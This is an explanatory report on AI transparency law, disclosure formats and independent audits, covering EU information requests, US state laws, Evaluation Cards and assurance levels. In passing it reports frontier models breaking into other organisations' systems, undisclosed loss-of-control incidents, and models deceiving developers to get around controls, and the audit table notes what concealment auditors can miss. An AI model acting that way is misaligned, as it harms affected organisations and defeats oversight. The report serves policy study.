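The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days later, also places the requests in that week. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's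 *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). It did not name them, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that they were in the US, Europe and Asia.

Companies received different questions. More than 30 had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that these were developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety:

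- how they protect their models against theft, by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Virkkunen said the safety request had not gone to every developer, because the Commission was already in close contact with some.

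Several of these questions concern companies' public claims, such as OpenAI's account of how it protects copies of GPT-6 Astra. The AI Office can demand the records behind such a claim. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send a second and then fine the company for not answering. The Commission can also test models itself and order a developer to take specific measures.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with the summer incidents in which the companies' models broke into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the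 Act covers the incidents. It isn't clear whether the requests were new or part of the August round, since Virkkunen said they covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August.

As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published any findings from the requests or fined anyone under these rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office updated an official advisory forum on its enforcement work. A month earlier, critics had complained about the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. Three months is not long for a regulator to study answers from more than 30 companies. But until the Commission publishes a decision, outsiders know only what it asked.

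More access will not settle every question about safety. An official could read every test result in OpenAI's files and still not know what the company means by its promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the office still has to rely partly on developers' own definitions of "safe" and their own views on when they have tested enough. She wants a public list of such choices that would make companies disclose what they decided without requiring any particular decision.

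## Disclosure duties in US state law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so binding disclosure duties come from states and cities. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for developers of the most advanced models. California also has a law on training data, and New York City requires employers to publish audits of some hiring software.

### California's SB 53

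California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

The law deals with catastrophic risk, which the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A false claim about a model's accuracy on invoices would therefore fall under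 ordinary consumer law.

Large developers must disclose five main kinds of information:

| What the company discloses | How specific it must be | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A new model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Plain facts | Mostly anyone |
| Its safety framework | How it "approaches" ten subjects, in its own terms | Anyone can read it, but checking whether the company follows it usually takes inside access |
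| Its assessments of a new model's catastrophic risks, and the results | Summaries | Mainly an investigator with the company's records |
| Catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | Summaries, normally every three months | Officials, who receive them in confidence |
| Critical safety incidents | A short statement, normally within 15 days | Officials, who receive it in confidence |

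The most specific items, such as the languages a model supports, can be checked by anyone but are also the least important. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to publish its prompts, number of attempts or margins of error. A system card that includes the required information counts as the required report.

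The ten subjects in the framework include safeguards, the security of unreleased models, and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company chooses the thresholds, and the law doesn't require them to be numerical. But once the company publishes a framework, it must comply with that framework, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerns this duty.

A company can still change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Readers may therefore not learn about a weakened safeguard until weeks after the change.

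### When a statement is false

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

The exception protects honest mistakes only if the statement was also reasonable. A company that misconfigured a test of biological risk and published the wrong score, as OpenAI did with a medical benchmark, would probably not have broken the law if its procedures were reasonable. To decide whether the statement was reasonable, a court would need to know what the company's staff knew at the time, and the evidence would mostly be in internal records.

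The ban on false or misleading statements is easiest to enforce against checkable claims. For example, "We tested the final version of the model for help with biological weapons" is false if the company tested only an earlier version. A vague statement could still be misleading if the company left out something important, but that is much harder to prove.

A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions. The statute doesn't give the public a way to challenge a redaction.

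Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The cap equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, while the EU's maximum fine for a bad training-data summary is at least 3% of annual revenue.

Legislators weakened several of these provisions before passing the bill. Late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, and made assessments of internal use confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a separate California Legislature analysis.

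### Trust but verify

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the law for having no systematic way to verify that companies comply. The group expects California to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and so to catch only fairly egregious cases. It also objects that a company could lawfully publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about the risks the law covers because it thinks them unimportant.

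The text of the statute largely supports both criticisms. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives the confidential reports, to review those about incidents, but doesn't give it the power to inspect a company or test a model. The statute mentions "external verifiability" only as something officials should consider when they recommend changes to the definition of who is covered.

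The law partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a violation of the law to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on any investigation. Such employees could expose a false statement that no outsider would recognise, but the state depends on one of them coming forward.

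In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's approach. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policies, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. They think SB 53 eases this dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the power to verify what the companies say. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill.

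Singer and colleagues are more persuasive about trust than about verification. They themselves say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Some of the writers have ties to the organisations involved. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 California report, now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen works at the Office of Emergency Services.

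California has shown that it can check companies' claims when it investigates. The attorney general's November lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told investigators about many more loss-of-control incidents than it had disclosed to the public. But the investigation followed an attack that OpenAI had already made public, so the case is weak evidence that SB 53 would have uncovered the difference.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the attack triggered none of the law's disclosure rules. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if it shows a materially higher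 catastrophic risk.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the law. The changes would cover incidents like the one in July, but developers would do the monitoring themselves.

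From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymised totals, so readers won't be able to compare it with any one company's statements.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter in its original form. In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it for requiring reasonable safeguards and barring the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The governor agreed to sign it only with amendments. These became law in March 2026 and, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California".

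Illinois followed in mid-2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The three laws have much the same definitions and published documents, but they differ in how anyone checks the contents:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Outside checks | The company says how far it used them | The company says whether it used them | Independent audit every year |
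| Main addition to the shared model | Whistleblower protections | A state oversight office | The audit |

New York's new office could develop expertise that an attorney general's staff may lack. But the RAISE Act doesn't include California's whistleblower protections, so the office may get fewer tips from inside companies. New York does require faster incident reports, within 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

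Legislators in New York, California and Illinois all considered mandatory independent audits. CSIS reports that New York removed them after fierce opposition, and that California added them to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed them. Illinois kept them, and is the first US state to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* adds that the Illinois law has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results.

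An auditor in Illinois could check a company's statement that it had followed its framework, and so verify some of the company's checkable claims. But a compliance audit can't make a vague framework specific. If a company promises "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor has to decide what that means or accept the company's own view.

In September 2026, California enacted SB 813, which starts a process for setting standards for outside verification bodies. It also enacted AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering audits. Transparency Coalition describes the two laws as a framework in which verification bodies can begin to work. Neither law restores the audit requirement that legislators had removed from SB 53.

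In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The pace of change is a good argument against writing a fixed list of safety tests into law, but a weaker one against audits, since an auditor can check whatever the company's current framework contains.

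### California's training-data law

AB 2013, California's law on training data, applies to far more companies than SB 53 because it has no threshold for revenue or computing power. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI offered to Californians have had to post documentation about their training data. The duty covers systems released since 2022, with a few exceptions such as systems used only for security. A developer must post the documentation before making a new or substantially modified system available.

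The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets covering 12 topics. Among other things, the developer must give:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, for which a general range is enough
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed any of it
- when the developer collected it and first used it
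- how the developer cleaned or processed it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

This is more than developers usually say about data in their system cards. OpenAI's one sentence about data in the GPT-6 Astra card, for example, gives no owners, dates or quantities. But the law doesn't require those details to be in the card, so a developer can post them on a separate page.

Readers will learn very little from some of the required answers. For example, almost any developer that trains on a large part of the web could truthfully answer that its data includes copyrighted works and personal information.

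Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, analyse this problem as one of three gaps between what such laws are meant to do and what they achieve. The first is a specification gap between a law's goal and the information it requires companies to disclose. For example, a novelist may want to know whether a company trained on her book, but AB 2013 entitles her only to a general answer about copyrighted material. Shen and colleagues call the disclosure she needs "membership access", as distinct from access to samples or to the whole dataset.

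A company could offer membership access through a search tool without publishing the data. It would still have to decide what counts as a match, because a training set might contain only a few quoted paragraphs of the novel or a pirated copy with different formatting.

The second gap is in enforcement. Shen and colleagues compare data disclosures with US food labels, which inspired many of the proposals, and find that even food labels are hard to police. AI disclosures are harder to police because nobody can recover a list of training data from a finished model the way a laboratory can measure the sugar in a biscuit.

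If a model reproduces a long passage from a book, that suggests the passage was in its training data. If it doesn't, the book may still have been in the data, because models can memorise text that they rarely or never repeat. The same passage may also appear in several datasets, so finding it doesn't prove which one the company used. Questioning a model also can't show whether the people in the data consented.

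Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a company used the data it listed and checking whether it listed everything. A checker with access to the listed data can compare how well the model predicts it with how well the model predicts similar text that the company did not use. Checking for omissions is much harder, because the checker has to guess what is missing before testing for it. Newspapers can test for their own articles, but outsiders cannot test for a dataset they don't know exists.

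AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to sue under California's general unfair competition law. A company could face consequences for a false disclosure, but the state would first need a reason to suspect the disclosure was false, and that reason would often have to come from a supplier, a data worker or an employee.

The third gap is between disclosure and its effect, since even an accurate summary may not change what developers do or what the public understands. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research finding that most people consider compulsory disclosures neither understandable nor useful. This problem is less serious for training data summaries than for consumer notices, because the most likely readers of the summaries are publishers, lawyers and researchers who know what they are looking for. But they can act only on details, which a high-level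 summary leaves out.

xAI challenged the law in federal court at the end of December 2025. It argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak, in breach of the US Constitution. In March 2026 the judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that information about datasets could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not explained what was distinctive about its own. The decision didn't settle whether the law is constitutional, and a developer with a more specific account of its secrets might do better.

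### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to deployers, in this case employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote. The city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

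The main result is the rate at which a tool recommends applicants from each group, divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool recommended 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women would be 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race.

These numbers are specific, and an outside auditor has calculated them. Another auditor could recalculate them from the applicants' records, but the public doesn't have those records. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a bad result still complies. That result might help a rejected applicant sue under discrimination law, which gives the employer a reason to avoid publishing it.

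Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

Not all of the 95% of employers necessarily broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool whose score is one factor among several may fall outside the definition unless that score outweighs every other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to publish that decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer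 that discloses nothing is breaking the law.

Employers could remove most of this uncertainty by adding a sentence that states whether they use such a tool and, if so, why they consider it exempt. If every large employer had to do this, an employee or a software supplier could contradict a false answer. Under the present rule, an employer that wrongly says nothing has made no statement to contradict.

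The city's own checks were not much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, staff misdirected 75% of them.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They could not confirm these cases because they shared some of the uncertainty about which tools were covered. Still, the difference suggests that much of the evidence was available to a checker who knew what to look for.

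### Colorado and the federal government

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, took a broader approach, covering systems used for important decisions such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers would have had to publish statements about their high-risk systems and how they managed the risk of discrimination, and deployers would have had to assess the systems' effects and notify the people concerned. The attorney general could have demanded the underlying records and used them to check many of the published claims.

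Colorado postponed the law and then rewrote it before those duties took effect. The remaining disclosure duties are scheduled to begin in January 2027, according to the compliance-advice site Tech Jacks Solutions. So there are no Colorado disclosures to assess yet.

President Trump's administration wants a single, lighter federal standard to replace many of these state laws. According to CSIS, Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, and an executive order that December created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law overriding state rules that it considers burdensome. Two earlier attempts in Congress to override state rules had failed (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus*).

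An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's disclosure duties remain in force unless a court or Congress stops them. Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding them by early December 2026. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

OpenAI has endorsed the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If Congress copied only what the three laws have in common, developers would still have to publish frameworks and summaries, but Illinois might lose its audit requirement before the first audit takes place in 2028.

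## Machine-readable disclosure records

The US state laws specify what companies must disclose but mostly leave the format to them, so companies publish prose on web pages and in PDFs. A machine-readable disclosure puts the same facts in defined data fields, such as "model version" and "number of test questions", so software can read and compare them.

Machine-readable records make gaps visible. If a developer doesn't say how many attempts a model had at each question, the field for attempts is empty. But a reader may not know whether the developer withheld the number or the field didn't apply. Blankvoort and colleagues therefore want developers to state when a field in an EU training-data summary doesn't apply.

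Fixed field names also let software compare documents. Model cards are hard to compare this way because hundreds of different section headings appear across them. Software could list every difference between the entries in the records for two versions of a model.

Software can also look for contradictions. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, a March 2026 manual for one of the main record formats, accidentally contains one. A sample record gives the model Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72. The interval should be about 57.4 to 59.0, but it seems to be centered on the confidence level, 95%, instead of the score. A one-line rule requiring each score to lie inside its interval would have caught the mistake.

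### How Evaluation Cards works

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that turns published test results into comparable records. The team includes researchers from Stanford and Hugging Face, as well as Michael Riegler, who led Simula's study of Anthropic's system card.

To decide what a record should contain, the team screened 748 papers, selected 52 on good evaluation practice, and extracted 730 recommendations from them. It also interviewed 12 people who run evaluations or use the results. Nearly all the technical interviewees raised reproducibility, and all the policy interviewees wanted to know who had reported a result.

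Developers rarely fill in extra forms, so the system relies on existing material. It combines a community repository of test results, public lists of models, and benchmark descriptions that a language model drafted from papers and web pages. Software then matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

Each score gets a path with five levels. Reuel and colleagues use the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 (99.4%) on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems:

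| Level | What it identifies | The GPT-5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that someone presents together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that test | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

A reader who saw only "99.4% on MATH" might compare it with another model's score on a different set of problems. The path helps to prevent that, but it doesn't fully specify what the score measures. Elsewhere in the paper, three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9%, and the highest comes from Artificial Analysis. The 99.4% is higher still, although its path also includes Artificial Analysis. It may cover only the advanced problems, or GPT-5 with a different reasoning setting.

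The website then adds four signals to the scores.

Reproducibility concerns the settings needed to repeat a test. For most tests, the record must give the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of agents need three more fields, which describe the software around the model, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The checking software flags a result if any required field is empty. This check is lenient, because a result can pass even if the record omits the prompt.

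**Completeness** is the average score across 28 fields that describe a benchmark and how people report its results. A full field scores 1, an empty field scores 0, and a field with two of its four parts filled scores 0.5.

**Provenance** shows whether the developer, an outside party or both together produced the score. It also lists the risks associated with the benchmark.

**Comparability** flags scores for the same model, test and metric that differ by more than 5% of the scale. It would flag the MATH-500 scores above, which differ by 14.2 points out of 100. The threshold doesn't account for random variation, so the check could also flag accurately reported scores from two runs of a short test.

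The site has no grades or rankings. *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the site, describes a company's benchmark score as "a claim, not an audited fact". According to the guide, the site shows how auditable a claim is but doesn't replace an audit.

### What its collection shows

In June 2026 the collection held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It is the source of tairc's figure that 96.5% of results lack a basic setting. For GPT-5, 202 of 213 results lacked one.

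In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' records contained none. Some developers may have published their settings in a document that the software didn't collect, so the true gap could be smaller.

The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, or three fields out of 28. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one of the automatically drafted descriptions. Among the benchmarks used for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore probably reflects how few descriptions the team had collected more than how badly people document their benchmarks.

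Independent confirmation was rare, with 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs having results from only one party. Scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups in which several organisations had used the same metric on the same model and test.

Some of these disagreements may come from confusion over names. For example, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. Reuel and colleagues checked samples of the automatic matching and found that it was correct for 98.3% of model names but only 77.4% of benchmark names. Wrongly merging two benchmarks creates a false disagreement, and wrongly splitting one can hide a real disagreement.

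Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The safety figure may understate how often developers are the only source, because the collection draws mainly on leaderboards, common testing software and volunteers' contributions. It probably misses many of the private safety tests that developers describe in their system cards.

### Other formats

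Several other formats grew out of the software bill of materials, an inventory of the parts in a software product. When researchers find a flaw in one part, a company can search its inventories to see which of its products contain that part. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have sections for AI.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers extended SPDX. They considered 103 fields and adopted 36, of which companies must fill in only a few, because they thought a short list would be more widely used. The format can hold 13 of the 14 kinds of information that the EU's AI Act requires when companies register high-risk systems or tests of them. It has no proper way to record who took part in the testing, which is one of the first things a checker would want to know.

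A CycloneDX record identifies the exact version of a model and can list the models it descends from. For instance, a sample record for an invented speech model in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* lists version 0.9.0 of its parent model. If someone found a flaw in the parent model, these records would make it easy to trace the models descended from it.

In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Sidhpurwala, Fox and three colleagues, all at the software company Red Hat, propose a "hazard-aware system card" that covers a whole product, including its filters and databases. Each known safety problem would get a number, such as ASH-2025-0142, much as security flaws do now. Software would create most of the card while engineers build the product, and could block a release if a hazard had no recorded response.

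| Format or standard | What it records | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | Test results, their settings and who reported them | Researchers and policymakers |
| SPDX | Models, datasets, their origins and licences | Legal and compliance staff |
| CycloneDX | Exact model versions, components, datasets and test scores | Security teams |
| Croissant | A dataset's files, structure and licence | People who share, find and load datasets |
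| Hazard-aware system card | A product's components, known hazards and fixes | Buyers and operations teams |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Organisations seeking certification, and their auditors |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's procedures, so a company could follow it without publishing a record of any particular model. The Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, encourages companies to document risks, but Sidhpurwala and colleagues found in 2025 that no common data format had emerged for doing so. The EU's training-data template has a fixed structure, but many answers are prose. Blankvoort and colleagues want the AI Office to add structured fields for the document's version, publication date and links to earlier versions.

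In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the closest thing to an official international list of minimum contents for AI inventories. Its seven groups cover the record itself, the system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The list is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a data format.

### A benchmark claim as a record

Suppose the company that sells the invented InvoiceReader 2.1 publishes its test result as a record, and the employee who fills it in makes two mistakes:

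| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | InvoiceReader 2.1 |
| Fingerprint of the model file | 7c41e9 |
| Test set and version | Amount Due, version 1 |
| Invoices tested | 2,000 |
| Correct answers | 1,924 |
| Score | 96.8% |
| Attempts per invoice | 1 |
| Scoring rule | |
| Date of test | 20 April 2026 |
| Tested by | The developer |

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes.

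Software would find both mistakes immediately. The scoring rule is missing, so a reader can't tell whether "€1,200" counts as correct when the invoice says "€1,200.00". The score is also wrong, because 1,924 out of 2,000 is 96.2%. Other checks need more than this one record:

| Question | Can software answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the test set really contain 2,000 invoices? | Yes, if it is public |
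| Can a buyer compare this score with the one for version 2.0? | Partly, by checking whether both records list the same test set and settings |
| Is this the model that customers use? | Yes, if they have the file, but not if they reach the model over the internet |
| Would the model get the same score again? | Only by running the test, which requires the model and the invoices |
| Did the company run the test ten times and report the best result? | No |
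| Had the model seen these invoices in training? | No, because the record doesn't describe the training data |
| Will it work on a particular customer's invoices? | No, the customer has to try it |

The record makes the claim specific and some of the evidence easier to find. Except for the arithmetic, though, it doesn't verify anything.

### False entries, box-ticking and rival formats

A company can enter a false number in a machine-readable record as easily as it can write a false sentence. Software that checks whether the numbers agree is better at catching mistakes than fraud, because a company that lies carefully will keep its numbers consistent. An investigator with the company's test logs could still disprove an entry such as "attempts per invoice: 1".

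Results from outside the company also make lying riskier, because software can compare them with the company's own figures. This deterrent is currently weak because most model-benchmark pairs in Evaluation Cards have results from only one source.

Fixed fields may also encourage companies to fill in every box without saying much. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as proof of good testing. Free-text fields can hold boilerplate too. For example, a sample ethics entry in the CycloneDX guide includes the warning that Qwen-7B "may still reflect societal biases", which is true of almost any language model.

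The same entry contains a factual error that is harder for software to catch. It describes Qwen-7B as trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, but those figures belong to Qwen3, a later family of models. Nothing in the sample record contradicts the figures, so software would need to compare them with a reliable record from the developer. The mistake does little harm in a manual, but a company could easily make it by copying text from one model's record to another.

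Companies can reduce box-ticking by using numbers, dates and fixed choices where possible, and by drawing entries directly from test logs. But Rajbahadur and colleagues report that in a trial at a large software company, software could fill only 40% of the fields for models from other developers. In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026) offer a tool for creating SPDX records and note that such tools remain scarce.

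Adding formats could also recreate the disorder of model cards. Health-data specialists have another format, HL7's *StructureDefinition ModelCard* (2025), which was still an early draft in August 2025. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares the fields of its own proposed security framework with those of SPDX and CycloneDX and finds minimal overlap with CycloneDX.

Several formats can coexist if software can translate between them. They serve different purposes, since a security team looking for a flawed component doesn't need the same record as a researcher comparing scores. But translation works only if fields with similar names mean the same thing. If one format defines "accuracy" as a model's score on its first attempt and another as its best of five, converting the records would hide the difference. The formats need shared definitions for the facts that matter most, such as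 the model version, the test set and who ran the test. The G7 list is a start, at least for inventories.

### Signed records and change logs

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group recommends that whoever creates a record sign it digitally. Readers can then check that the named party signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. For example, a hospital that receives a record through a reseller can tell whether the reseller changed it. The company also can't later deny having made the claim.

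A signed record can still contain false claims. If the company that sells InvoiceReader signed its record with the wrong score, the signature would still be valid. Other cryptographic methods aim to prove that a company ran a particular test on a particular model.

Signatures don't stop a company from replacing one signed record with another. To detect a replacement, readers need the earlier versions and a public log of changes. For example, when OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores in September 2026, a reader with signed records of both versions could have proved which numbers had changed.

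Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate such a log with an invented health chatbot. Users find they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrities' wellness trends. The company gives the hazard a number, strengthens a filter, and tells the chatbot to refer such questions to a medical professional. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card, which lists the date, the hazard number and the parts of the system that changed.

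That is much more useful than a silent update, because a hospital using the chatbot would know which problem to test for. But the sample log skips from version 1.0 to 1.2 without explaining what happened to 1.1, a gap that software could easily flag. The incident report is available only inside the company. The entry lists "strengthened guardrails" as the fix but doesn't include the rate of dangerous answers before and after, so a reader can't tell whether it worked.

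## Checks by outsiders with privileged access

A signed record can prove who made a claim, but the evidence behind many important claims stays inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, argues that selected outsiders should examine that evidence and report on it. Brundage also led the 2020 paper on verifiable claims. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work and would benefit from demand for it.

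### The argument for deep access

The argument has four steps:

1. Some details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential, such as how a company protects its models from theft.
2. It takes expertise to interpret them.
3. Companies have commercial reasons to judge their own products leniently, and letting companies check themselves has worked badly in other industries.
4. Publication alone therefore can't tell people how far to trust a developer, so independent experts need to see the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions.

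The first step is true but easy to apply too broadly, because the company usually decides what counts as confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that confidential evidence will become more important, partly because developers may keep some dangerous models for internal use, where the public can't test them.

The conclusion also leaves open who should do the auditing. A regulator that can demand documents could read the same files, but Brundage and his co-authors prefer private auditors, including nonprofits, because governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed. Readers of an audit report still have to trust the auditor instead of the company, which helps only if the auditor is competent and independent.

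The proposal covers developers whose models are at most about a year behind the best, and mainly those that don't release their models for download. It doesn't cover a bank that merely uses a chatbot.

### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" can describe three weeks of testing or several years of monitoring. The paper therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs are loose estimates:

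| Level | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks with one system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with direct evidence for most conclusions | Negligence, cherry-picked results, policies that staff ignore | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
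| AAL-3, high | Several years, with all the company's activities open to inspection | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

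OpenAI claims, for example, that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour on internal coding tasks. An AAL-1 auditor would largely accept OpenAI's account of how it chose and graded the tasks, so the audit would not verify the claim. An AAL-2 auditor could rerun the comparison and look for tasks OpenAI had left out.

Checking a claim to have disclosed every loss-of-control incident would require AAL-3 or higher, because the auditor would have to look for records that the company hadn't offered. An auditor who saw only the 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed could have confirmed all of them and still missed the others that California alleges.

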